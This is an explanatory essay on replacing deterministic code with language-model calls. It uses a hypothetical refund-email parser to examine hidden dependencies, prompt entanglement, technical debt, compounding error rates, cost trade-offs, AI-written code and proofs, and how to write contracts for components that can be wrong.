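# Replacing deterministic code with model calls: hidden dependencies, technical debt and safety costs

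## What changes when code becomes a model call

In a model call, a program sends a request to a machine-learning model and uses the answer. The model is usually a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The provider, the organisation that runs the model, is usually not the company that wrote the program. Programmers now use model calls for jobs that fixed code used to do, such as extracting figures from a letter or deciding which department should handle a complaint. The switch can take an afternoon and may change only one line of the program, which looks much like the line it replaced.

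### What callers of ordinary code can rely on

Programs consist largely of functions, which take an input, do a fixed job and return an output. Deterministic code returns the same output whenever it receives the same input and state. State is anything else the code reads, such as a database or the clock. A programmer who calls a well-made function also knows what type of output to expect, such as a date or a whole number, and what happens when the input makes no sense. If a result looks odd, the programmer can find the line of code that produced it.

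A deterministic function can still return wrong answers for years. But it returns the same wrong answer for the same input, and once somebody corrects the faulty line, it stays corrected.

For a while, Excel users could put a deterministic function and a model call in neighbouring cells. SUM adds up a range of numbers. COPILOT, a preview feature, looked like any other formula but sent its text and the cells it referred to to a language model. Microsoft warned users that COPILOT's results could change over time "even with the same arguments", and told them to use formulas such as SUM for any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility.

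### The refund reader

A hypothetical online shop receives 10,000 refund emails a day, and for years it has parsed them with a 600-line rule-based program. One pattern finds order numbers, another finds amounts next to a currency sign, and a list of keywords identifies the reason for the refund. Emails that match no rule go to staff. The number of rules has grown, but they still miss emails like one saying the kettle "is in two pieces" that contains none of the listed keywords.

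A programmer replaces the 600 lines with a model call, using a short prompt to extract the order number, amount, currency and a reason code from each email. If a customer writes that the kettle from order 48213 arrived cracked and asks for the 35 euros back, the model returns 48213, 35.00, EUR, DAMAGED. The payments system uses that record to send the money, a fraud score uses it to flag suspicious claims, and a monthly report counts refunds by reason. The programmer doesn't change the code of those three systems.

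### What goes into a model call

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. Everything that shapes those probabilities is in effect part of the component the shop has just installed, but the shop controls only some of it.

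| Part | In the refund reader | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | One field in the request | The shop picks the name; the provider decides what runs under it, and until when |
| Prompt | Standing instructions plus the customer's email | The shop writes the instructions; the customer writes the email |
| Settings | Length limit, degree of randomness, output format | The shop, as far as the provider accepts them |
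| Harness | Software that assembles the prompt, supplies any tools and handles the reply | The shop if it wrote the harness, otherwise a vendor |
| Serving system | The machines and software that run the model | The provider |

The model name may refer to a snapshot, which the provider presents as a fixed version, or to an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version. Messages in the prompt can also differ in priority. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create a model response*, gives each message a role, and instructions in the "developer" or "system" role take precedence over those in the "user" role. The shop's instructions would go in a developer or system message, and the email in a user message.

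Anthropic's *Messages examples* describes an interface that keeps nothing between requests, so a program that holds a conversation has to send the whole history each time. OpenAI also lets a caller attach a stored conversation, and its system adds the earlier items to the input. The refund reader needs neither, since each email stands alone, but a team that uses stored conversations relies on the provider's servers to hold part of its input.

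The rest of the request consists of settings. Anthropic has callers set a maximum number of tokens, and the answer stops at that limit even if it is unfinished. Microsoft's reference for models on its Azure cloud describes a format setting that lets the caller require a JSON schema, a machine-checkable description of the fields and types an output must have. The schema fixes the shape of the refund record but doesn't ensure that the amount is right. The model call may also return something the old reader never produced. In OpenAI's interface, a message can contain a refusal instead of the requested text, and its status can be "incomplete".

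The division of control shown in the table can change. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many providers' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Requests through OpenRouter that still include the setting succeed, but it has no effect, so a shop that had chosen its temperature carefully would see no error.

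The harness, the software around the model, also changes. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three harness changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another had a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour, and the third added a line to the standing instructions. The changes affected Anthropic's kit for building agents but not its API, which other companies' programs use to reach the models directly. Two customers using the same model at the same time could therefore have had different experiences, depending on whose harness they used.

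In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, Dingler (2026) sensibly concludes that callers should keep everything that determines the model's input under version control, including templates, examples, formatting code, settings and the identity of the model. A change to any of these is a change to the component. The caller's version control does not cover the serving system, however. Even when none of these change, the same request can return different answers, and the provider can alter the behaviour without telling anyone.

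### Technical debt

Programmers use debt as a metaphor for work that is quick now but creates more work later. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on building investment software, Ward Cunningham (1992) wrote that "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code using what it has learned. Until then, every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest. Cunningham was defending incremental development and did not object to borrowing itself, but he warned that unpaid debt could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

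By this measure, the shop's old reader already had a lot of technical debt, because programmers had added special cases for years without rewriting it. Replacing it with a model call removes much of that debt in a day. The new code is shorter and cleaner, so a reviewer who looked only at the code would call the replacement an improvement, but it may have added new debt elsewhere.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argues that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and a further set at the level of the system. Engineers keep large programs manageable by dividing them into components with stated jobs, so that each component can ignore how the others work. Machine learning weakens these boundaries because people use it exactly where they cannot write the desired behaviour down as rules.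 What the component does then depends on data, and other components come to depend on whatever it actually does. Refactoring, unit tests and the deletion of dead code, the usual ways of repaying technical debt, do not remove those dependencies.

Sculley and colleagues give an example that applies to the shop. If a model has learned from a slightly miscalibrated input, correcting that input can damage the model, because it had fitted itself to the error. Suppose the old refund reader filed every vague email under OTHER, and the fraud score learned to associate OTHER with dubious claims. The new reader is better and finds a proper reason for most of those emails, so the fraud score loses a signal it relied on, even though nobody introduced a bug. Sculley and colleagues also described dependants that a model's owner doesn't know about and models stacked to correct other models, both of which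 make such damage harder to trace.

Their paper draws on the experience of engineers and doesn't measure debt. They concede that there is no strict metric for technical debt, which they use as a metaphor. The mechanisms they describe are easier to check than the amount of debt those mechanisms create.

### Entanglement

Entanglement is the mechanism that matters most for a prompt. Sculley and colleagues summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Their example was a model trained on input signals x1 to xn. The weight that training gives each signal depends on all the others, so if the values of x1 shift, or somebody adds a new signal, the model may use the remaining signals differently. They extended the principle to settings, data selection and nearly every other adjustment.

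A hosted model's weights stay put when the shop edits its prompt. The entanglement comes in through the text. Write s for the standing instructions and e for the email, and let the model produce order number o, amount a, currency c and reason r in that order. The probability of a complete record is then

P(o, a, c, r | s, e) = P(o | s, e) × P(a | s, e, o) × P(c | s, e, o, a) × P(r | s, e, o, a, c)

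The instructions s appear in every factor. No part of the prompt affects only the currency field, and the reason code depends on the currency the model has just written.

Suppose the shop starts selling in Canada, and the "$" sign becomes ambiguous. The programmer adds a sentence to the prompt asking the model to use the delivery country to distinguish US from Canadian dollars. The currencies come out right, and the programmer moves on. But the new sentence also draws the model's attention to delivery, and some emails about parcels that arrived both late and crushed, which used to come back as DAMAGED, now come back as LATE. The payments are still correct, but the monthly report shows a courier problem that does not exist. In the 600-line reader, the currency rule and the reason rule were separate pieces of code, so editing one could not affect the other unless they shared data.

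That story is invented, but Anthropic's April incident has the same structure. The line it had added to its coding agent's instructions only limited length, to 25 words between tool uses and, unless the task required more, 100 words in final answers. Several weeks of internal testing showed no drop in performance. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and found a 3% drop for two models on one evaluation. It withdrew the line four days after release. Anthropic attributes the harm to the combination of the line with other prompt changes, which makes this another case of entanglement.

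Controlled experiments point the same way. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a model had already solved, derived five constraints from each successful answer, such as its length or method, and gave the model the tasks again with those constraints attached. Although the model's earlier answers already met the constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 21 models tested, solved only 91.4% of the tasks on average, and several others fell below 70%. Some of that loss comes from rewording of any kind. When the researchers lengthened the text of mathematics problems without changing the meaning, six open models kept 93% to 98% of their earlier successes, compared with 87% to 91% with the constraints. Paraphrasing a prompt can therefore lose a few correct answers even when its meaning stays the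 same.

Instructions also interfere with each other, and no error appears when a model drops one. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) put one to twenty instructions in a single prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 22 that a machine could check. With one instruction, three commercial models complied about 96% of the time. With twenty, the share of instructions followed fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. These figures overstate the interference because some prompts included contradictions, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A more informative test looked at pairs of instructions, excluding 15 impossible pairs. If two instructions did not interact, the chance of a model satisfying both would be the product of the separate chances. About 12% of the pairs did significantly worse than that, though the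 reported interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%, so the true share may be lower. The instruction to output JSON, which a shop would also give its refund reader, had the most conflicts.

The general decline is well established. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) treats it as a finding that several groups have replicated, one of them with 20 models and up to 500 instructions. Still, most edits to a prompt probably leave most answers unchanged, so "everything" overstates what usually happens. But the shop can no longer tell from reading an edit which answers will stay the same.

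Sculley and colleagues suggested isolating models where a problem splits naturally into parts. The shop could use one call for the reason code and another for the remaining fields, so that a sentence about currencies never reaches the reason-code call. That would double the requests to 20,000 a day, and both calls would still depend on the same model.

### From a trained model to a rented one

The teams that Sculley and colleagues wrote about trained their own models. They had the training data and the finished weights, and when an input to their system kept shifting they could freeze a copy and use it until they had vetted the new version. A team that calls a hosted model has none of this. It cannot inspect the model or keep a copy, and a snapshot lasts only until its retirement, the date after which the provider no longer serves it. (A team that runs an openly published model on its own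 machines can still freeze it, and takes on the work of running it.)

Renting a model also removes some old technical debt, because the shop has no training pipeline to maintain and no training data to clean. Instead, a programmer adjusts a prompt by trial and error until the answers look right, which fits the prompt to one particular model. Breunig (2026), in *The Problem is Prompt Debt*, describes how this builds up: users report errors, the team adds a sentence for each, later sentences interfere with earlier ones, and the accumulated fixes fail in new ways on any other model. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* supports the last point. It says that examples of how to use a tool, which Anthropic once recommended above all else, now constrain its newest models.

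Researchers have tried to count this debt using comments in which programmers admit it, such as "TODO: fix this properly". *PromptDebt* (2025) examined 93,142 Python files that use language-model interfaces and found that prompt design was the main source of debt specific to such models, at 6.61% of the admitted cases. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) compared 159 language-model projects with 159 older machine-learning projects and found nearly the same share of comments admitting debt, 3.95% against 4.10%. Debt took longer to appear in the language-model projects, a median of 492 days against 204, but then accumulated rapidly.

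Those rates are only a rough guide. When Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 of the comments that their software had flagged in language-model projects, 44% were not admissions of debt, and most of the projects were tools and infrastructure rather than applications like the shop's. Comments also record only the debt that somebody noticed. Dingler expects most prompt debt to go unadmitted, because a team with no specification and no tests cannot tell when a prompt has got worse. Dingler also suggests cost as a reason the tests are missing, since ordinary tests cost next to nothing to run, while the provider charges for every run of a prompt's tests. If the shop checked each edit five times on each of 500 emails, approving one sentence about Canadian dollars would take 2,500 paid calls.

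The provider can also withdraw the service. Microsoft removed the COPILOT function from Excel on September 14, 2026 (Microsoft, *COPILOT Function*). Workbooks keep the last values it returned, but any cell that uses it shows a #NAME? error when recalculated.

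## Deciding whether to replace the code

The programmer who replaced the shop's 600 rules with a prompt had compared the prompt only with the old reader, leaving out two other designs. The comparison also covered only how well each reader worked on the first day, and most of the drawbacks appear later.

### Four options

The shop could do any of these:

- Keep the rules. Programmers go on adding patterns, and staff read the emails that match none of them.
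- Generate new code. A model studies old emails and writes a better parser once. The shop tests the parser and then runs it like any other deterministic code.
- Call a model on every email, as the programmer did.
- Run the rules first, and call the model only for the emails they can't read.

### The case for the model call

Customers can describe a broken kettle in more ways than anybody can list, and a language model copes with most of them without a rule for each. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, measured how much this matters on 5,680 invoices, many of them poorly scanned, from hundreds of vendors. Code that used only regular expressions, which match fixed patterns of characters, got 20.3% of the key fields exactly right. One call to Claude Opus 4.5 per invoice got 80.0%. The patterns did worst where the reader needs context, with 10.1% of customer names and 9.2%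 of currency amounts. (The paper's text calls this an 80-point gap, but its own table gives about 60.)

The shop's rules would probably do much better than that, since programmers have spent years fitting them to one shop's emails. The model also still got one field in five wrong. But the direction of the result is believable and fits the experience of people who have maintained keyword lists.

A prompt also takes little work to write. Rules need maintenance too. A new courier or product breaks some pattern, and after a few years nobody dares to delete a rule because nobody remembers which emails need it. The fair comparison is therefore between a model call and rules that somebody has to keep repairing.

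### What a 1% error rate means

Suppose the model processes 10,000 emails a day and gets the whole record right for 99% of them. It then produces 100 wrong records a day, or 36,500 a year, and the payments system cannot distinguish them from correct ones. The old rules fail more often, but most of their failures are visible because an email that matches no rule goes to a member of staff. A shop comparing the model with the rules should therefore count wrong records and unread emails separately.

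Errors add up when a program makes several calls in a row. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the errors are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 and 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818

At 10,000 emails a day, a ten-step chain would make at least one error on about 960 emails, and a twenty-step chain on about 1,820. The refund reader needs only one call, but ten is an ordinary number for an agent, a program in which the model chooses each next step. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 10.1 model calls when an agent did everyday tasks such as moving an alarm.

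Failures at different steps are often not independent, since a model that mishandles an email at one step may well mishandle it at the next. This overlap makes a chain more reliable. If each of ten steps fails on 1% of emails, the chain succeeds 99% of the time when all the steps fail on the same emails, and 90% of the time when their failures never overlap. Assuming independence gives about 90.4%, which is close to the worst case.

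The same overlap is harmful in a safety check. Suppose the shop adds a second model call that reviews each record and misses 1% of errors. One of the day's 100 wrong records gets through if those misses are independent of the first model's errors, but all 100 get through if the second call misreads the same emails as the first.

Correlation between errors on different emails also matters. If errors were independent, the daily count would nearly always stay between 70 and 130, and staff could plan for it. If emails instead came in groups of 50 similar ones, and the model got each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the average would still be 100 wrong records a day. But about one day in twenty would have 250 or more, and about one in seven would have none. A programmer who spot-checked the new reader on a day with no wrong records would find no errors.

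### A year's costs

The table below compares the four options over a year. Every input is an assumption that a real shop would replace with its own figures. A model call costs $0.002, a programmer's day $600 and an hour of staff time $25. Staff take a minute to read an email. The rules leave 10% of emails for staff, and the generated code leaves 5%. Where the shop uses a model, 1% still go to staff.

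| US dollars a year | Keep the rules | Generated code | Model on every email | Rules first, then model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fees | 0 | under 100 | 7,300 | 730 |
| Testing | 2,400 | 3,600 | 7,200 | 8,400 |
| Monitoring | 1,200 | 1,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Migration to a new model version | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Upkeep of rules or prompt | 12,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Staff reading the remaining emails | 152,000 | 76,000 | 15,200 | 15,200 |
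| Total | 167,600 | 89,800 | 45,900 | 43,500 |
| Delay per email | under 1 ms | under 1 ms | a few seconds | a few seconds for one email in ten |

The migration row is there because providers retire model versions, so the shop has to move whether it wants to or not.

The fee is the least certain entry. García-Carrasco and colleagues paid about $0.00013 for a very short question to a cheap model. At that rate, the shop would pay $480 a year. Trooskens and colleagues calculated about $0.0215 per request for a large model, using token prices that look high, which would bring the shop's annual fee to $78,000. At the higher rate, the shop would spend about $117,000 a year in total if it called the model on every email, and $51,000 if it used the rules first.

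Running the tests is a minor expense. Checking one edit to the prompt takes 2,500 calls, which cost $5 at the assumed price. Most of the testing budget goes to paying people to write down the right answers for 500 emails and read the failures.

Delay barely matters for refunds. In the invoice test, the regular expressions took 0.6 milliseconds and the direct model call took 6.3 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 emails a day would need 17.6 hours of model time, but the shop can send many requests at once and no customer is waiting at a screen for the result. If the same call ran when a customer clicked "pay now", a six-second wait could be too long.

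The table omits the cost of wrong records, which can reverse its ranking. This example assumes that each day the old rules misread 18 of the 9,000 emails they handle, the generated code misreads 19 of its 9,500, and the model misreads 70 of the 9,000 easier emails and 30 of the 1,000 harder ones. If each wrong record costs $2 to correct, using the rules first is still the cheapest option, at about $79,000 a year. At $10 each, the generated code is cheapest at $159,000, while the old rules cost $233,000 and using the model on every email costs $411,000. The generated code becomes cheaper than the rules-first design when each wrong record costs more than about $4.40.

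Calling the model on every email is never the cheapest option under these assumptions. This result depends on the rules being more accurate than the model on the emails they accept. A shop may never have measured this, because its staff see only the emails that the rules reject. It would learn more from checking a few hundred accepted emails by hand than from any refinement of the fee estimate.

### Studies of admitted debt

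The upkeep row is a guess about technical debt, and it would be better to base it on evidence. Selvanayagam and colleagues come closest to providing that evidence. They followed more than five million additions and removals of comments through the histories of 477 open-source Python repositories, 159 of which had no machine learning. The rest were language-model and machine-learning projects, which had nearly the same share of admitted debt as each other.

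Developers admitted technical debt in 3.23% of comments in the software without machine learning, compared with roughly 4% in the other two groups. The median time before the first admission was 1,005 days in the software without machine learning, about twice as long as in the language-model projects.

Developers of language-model software eventually removed 49.1% of all admitted debt, but they removed the first admission in a file in only 4.2% of files. Shortcuts in the first version tend to stay. The figure for software without machine learning was also 4.2%, so the shop faces this risk with 600 lines of rules as much as with a prompt.

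Selvanayagam and colleagues also propose three new types of debt. In the first, programmers write workarounds for missing or faulty parts of a model's supporting software, with comments such as "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". In the second, they leave provisional code in place until an outside library catches up. In the third, they postpone tuning for graphics processors. These types made up 22.4% of the 143 comments the researchers could classify, so the evidence for them is only about 32 comments. The shop may well have to write workarounds and wait for libraries, but tuning for graphics processors is the provider's job.

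Admitted debt is a weak measure. The researchers found many false alarms in the language-model projects but didn't check the other two groups in the same way. The gap between language-model and machine-learning projects, 0.15 percentage points, is too small to be reliable given that uncertainty. A project's age also affects the result. In an earlier study of machine-learning projects, the median file acquired its first admitted debt after 10 days. When Selvanayagam and colleagues repeated the measurement on projects from the same collection, the median was 441 days. They attribute the change to experimental files disappearing as projects matured. They also report a median of 1,144 days before the first admission in a language-model file, which is hard to understand because the projects date from after November 2022 and data collection ended less than 1,100 days later.

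The rate also depends on the method. After removing duplicates and other uninformative comments, *PromptDebt* found admissions in only 1.77% of comments in code that uses language models, less than half the rate in the newer study. In a sample of 998 admissions sorted by hand, 66 concerned prompts, 45 model settings, 43 frameworks for building on models, 21 the cost of calls and 6 further training or examples. The remaining 82% fitted none of these categories. The code dates from January 2024 or earlier, so the models and libraries it was written for are now old.

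Neither study compares a set of rules with the model call that replaced it, so the shop can't take its upkeep figure from them. Its own records of the time programmers spent on the old reader would be a better source.

### Having a model write the code

The ease of writing a prompt used to be a strong argument for the model call, because writing 600 lines of rules took weeks. A model can now write those 600 lines in an afternoon. Several research groups have gone further and automatically turned repeated model calls into code.

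García-Carrasco and colleagues recorded an agent doing three kinds of recurring task in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They gave the records to a second agent, which wrote a workflow for each kind of task. A step in a workflow could be ordinary code, a model's choice from a limited set of options, or free text from a model. On 30 new instances of the tasks, the workflows succeeded on all 30 and the original agent on 29. The median workflow run cost 98 times less than the agent's and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46.

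Whether this pays depends on how often the task recurs. If building the workflow costs C, an agent run costs a and a workflow run costs r, the investment pays off after

C / (a − r)

runs, which came to between 31 and 50. Trooskens and colleagues did a similar calculation in tokens for simpler tasks, each needing a single model call, and got about 17. The shop receives 17 emails every two and a half minutes. But neither calculation includes anybody's salary. If a programmer spends ten days generating and testing the new parser, at a cost of $6,000, saving $0.002 per email repays it only after 3 million emails, or 300 days. The shop has better reasons to generate code than the fee.

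The 30 successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. As García-Carrasco and colleagues point out, a workflow with a true success rate of 90% could produce that result, and for the shop 90% would mean 1,000 failures a day. The results also depended on how many examples the second agent saw. With only one record of each task, the alarm workflow solved 4 of 10 new instances and the workflow for removing songs solved 2, because the agent had written a parser for the one phrasing it had seen. With three records, both workflows solved all 10. The shop could supply years of emails, but generated code will still fail on a phrasing that is in none of them.

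The experiment also hints at which jobs still need a model. Code alone could remove songs released before or after a given year, since the request states the year. Requests that named a music genre still needed a model to choose among the genres in the library. The shop could likewise split the work by field. Code can find an order number, look up the order and check the amount and currency against it. A model would then only choose a reason from a fixed list. If it misread the reason, the monthly report or the fraud score could be wrong, but the amount in the record could not change.

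Trooskens and colleagues tested a design of this kind on their invoices, in which generated code controlled the process and used narrow model calls for extraction. It matched the direct call on key fields, at 80.0%, and scored 80.4% on individual lines, compared with 74.5% for the direct call. Its median time was 2.7 seconds, but some retries took up to three minutes and pulled the average above ten seconds. They recommend pure code where every step has a well-defined answer, this mixed design where some steps require understanding language, and agents only where the program has to discover the steps while running. Their advice seems right, though several of them work for XY.AI Labs, which has an interest in the approach.

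Generated code creates technical debt of its own. The code in their experiment averaged 23.8 on a standard measure of how many separate paths run through a function, compared with 8 for human code. Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, reviewed 104 sources on code written with language models and found frequent reports of messy code, poor design and missing documentation. They also describe teams that add generated code faster than anybody can understand it. Most of this is opinion and experience, since 73 of the sources were blogs, forum posts and industry reports. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) adds that somebody has to install and update whatever the generated scripts need to run. Still, the shop can read this code, keep a copy and test it for almost nothing, and the code stays the same until somebody edits it.

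### Proofs written by AI

Tests can miss errors, and a parser that nobody wrote by hand may contain strange ones. Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee because a small, trusted program checks a mathematical proof that the code meets a stated specification. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make them far less work, and argued that it does little harm if a model makes things up here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

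The prediction has held up well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The properties were narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and guarantee a normal exit for inputs under 64 megabytes in a mathematical model of a particular type of chip running Linux.

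A guarantee that a parser never crashes would be useful if the parser reads untrusted input, but it wouldn't show that the parser's output is correct, since a parser that labels every email OTHER also never crashes.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between passing a check and being correct. The researchers used another group's published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 solve small programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had little to prove beyond the absence of certain errors. Only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separate definition of the right answer. The 1.9% figure understates quality, because the test requires a reference to that definition and rejects good conditions written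 elsewhere. But even in the researchers' own system, where every proof has such a reference, 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

Models can also get the specification wrong in ways that are hard to spot. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The paper concludes that "a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result," which is hard to dispute even though Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification.

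A programmer could specify many properties of the refund reader, such as that it always returns a record or passes the email to staff, and that the currency always matches the order. Being able to prove such properties easily strengthens the case for handling order numbers, amounts and currencies in code.

To prove that the reader always recognises damage, even when a customer writes that a kettle arrived "in two pieces", somebody would first have to define every way a customer might describe damage. A shop with that definition could turn it into rules and would not need the model. Choosing the reason code therefore remains a job for a model call or a person. The shop can still prove that the code around the call behaves correctly, for example that the payments system never refunds more than the customer paid, whatever the model outputs.

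## Writing a contract for a component that can be wrong

If the shop uses a model, its payments system will sometimes receive wrong records. The people who maintain that system need to know what they can still rely on. Programmers write this down in a contract, which sets out a component's guarantees to its users about inputs, outputs and failures.

### Design by contract

In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Bertrand Meyer (1992) took the idea of a contract from business. In one of his examples, a customer in Paris gives a courier a package of no more than 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. Each side's obligation benefits the other, so the courier, for instance, doesn't have to deal with packages that are too heavy or unpaid.

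In software, a contract is between a function and the code that calls it. A precondition is what the caller must ensure before the call, and a postcondition is what the function must ensure when it returns. An invariant is a condition on an object, such as a stored order, that holds when the program creates the object and after every operation that other code can perform on it.

The shop never wrote a contract for its old parser, but a programmer could have worked one out from the code:

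- Precondition: the input is the text of one email.
- Postcondition: the parser returns either a record or "no match". In a record, the order number and the amount both appear in the email, the currency fits the sign next to the amount, and the reason is one of the listed codes.
- Invariant: refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid for it.

The parser keeps no data between emails, so the invariant belongs to the order, and the payments system has to preserve it.

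Meyer's contracts also determine which side is at fault. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the function. He wanted each condition to be one side's responsibility, and opposed having both sides check it just in case. He saw run-time checks mainly as a debugging aid that programmers could switch off in code they trusted.

Under one of Meyer's rules, a replacement may accept more inputs than the old version or guarantee more about its results, but it may not accept fewer inputs or guarantee less. The shop's model call accepts more inputs, because it can read emails that the old parser rejected. But it guarantees less, because the parser could only return an amount that appeared in the email, whereas a model can return any number. By this rule, the model call was not a valid replacement, even if it is right more often.

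### The missing specification

Arguably, a model call can't have a testable contract at all. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) make this case in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, using the example of a system that writes captions for images. Programmers use machine learning for this task "exactly because we do not have a specification in the first place". Nobody can write down rules for a good caption, so there are none to check a caption against. With tax software, by contrast, each return is right or wrong, and users wouldn't accept a program that got 98% of them right.

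Without a specification, it is also hard to tell which component caused an error. The captioning system used three models in a row: one listed the objects in the image, one wrote 500 possible sentences, and one chose among them. For one picture, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The first model had detected a blender that wasn't there, though with low confidence. The second had written an implausible sentence, and the third had picked it. For another picture, the caption got worse after researchers corrected the list of objects by hand.

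Kästner and colleagues then weaken their own argument by noting that ordinary software rarely has a complete specification either. Most specifications are informal documentation, many cover only part of the behaviour, and some exist only in people's heads. Programmers manage because they can usually work out the missing part when they need it, which is how the shop's 600 rules ran for years.

Other researchers have changed what they expect a specification to contain. According to *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Berry holds that the specification of a learned component consists of the measures used to evaluate it, the acceptable values of those measures, and the context that justifies them. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) similarly recommends stating performance requirements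 as numbers with tolerances. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) accepts that written requirements can't fully define what such a system should do, and uses example data to cover the rest. By these standards, 500 emails with agreed answers and a limit of 1% wrong records make up a specification that is incomplete but that the shop can test against.

It also helps to separate describing a task from checking its result, as *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) does. Checking can be much easier. Nobody can write a rule that finds the amount in every email, but a line of code can check that the amount the model returns is no more than the customer paid.

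So the argument succeeds against a complete specification, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to test.

A contract can also fail because of something outside the component. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies a formula by Zave and Jackson to machine learning:

D, S ⊨ R

If the assumptions D about the world are true and the component meets its specification S, the requirement R is guaranteed. Suppose the shop requires that every customer gets the right refund, and specifies that the reader returns one record per email. The requirement is then guaranteed only if each email concerns one order. A customer who complains about two orders in one email gets one refund, even though the reader met its specification. The contract should therefore state the assumptions, so that somebody can notice when they stop being true.

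### Four kinds of promise

The promises in a contract for a model call differ mainly in how the shop can find out whether they hold.

Some clauses concern only the form of the record. For the refund reader, one could be: "Every record has an order number, an amount, a currency and a reason, and the reason is one of the listed codes." Code can check this for every email without using the email's content.

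Others concern facts that the shop can look up: "The order exists, and the amount is no more than the customer paid for it." Code can check this every time too, but a wrong record can still pass, such as when a customer who paid 90 euros asks for 35 back and the model outputs 53.

For the errors that remain, the shop can only promise a rate: "At most 1% of records have a wrong field." This means little unless the clause also names the emails it covers. In the previous section's example, the model misread 70 of 9,000 easier emails and 30 of 1,000 harder ones, or 1% overall. If harder emails grew from 10% to 30% of the total, perhaps because of a faulty product, the daily count of wrong records would rise to

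7,000 × 70/9,000 + 3,000 × 30/1,000 ≈ 144

The model would be no worse than before, but the overall rate would now be 1.4%. The clause should therefore name a population, such as English-language refund emails from the last three months. (How many emails the shop must check to support the promise is a question for testing.)

A promised rate also changes Meyer's rules about blame. One wrong record no longer breaks the contract, so it isn't a bug on either side, and the payments system has to handle it.

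Finally, some questions need a person's judgement, such as whether the reason code for a parcel that arrived both late and crushed should be LATE or DAMAGED. A clause can't promise the right answer, but it can specify who decides: "Where staff disagree about a reason code, the head of customer service chooses." Disagreement also affects the promised error rate. If two careful employees disagree about 4% of reason codes, a measured error rate of 1% depends heavily on whose answers the shop used.

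*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) builds probability into the contract and treats two agents that satisfy the same contract as equivalent with respect to that contract. Such agents can still differ in ways the contract doesn't cover. For example, two refund readers could both satisfy all the clauses above and still use OTHER at very different rates, which could distort the fraud score.

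### Constrained decoding

Promises about form are the easiest to keep, because the software that runs the model can enforce them while the model writes. This technique, constrained decoding, works as follows:

1. The software turns the schema into a grammar, which determines what may come next at each point in the record.
2. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual.
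3. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the record is complete.

If P(t) is the model's probability for token t, and V(t) is 1 when the grammar allows t and 0 when it doesn't, the new probability is

P′(t) = P(t)V(t) / Σ P(u)V(u)

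where the sum runs over all tokens u. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give an equivalent formula and point out that the method looks only one token ahead. A permitted token can therefore lead to a record that the model would have considered unlikely as a whole.

*ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer this as a service, but each supports only some features of JSON Schema. Even in this mode, none of the models tested produced valid output for a 369-field schema for company filings. A schema with four fields should not cause this problem, but the shop still has to handle refusals and unfinished answers.

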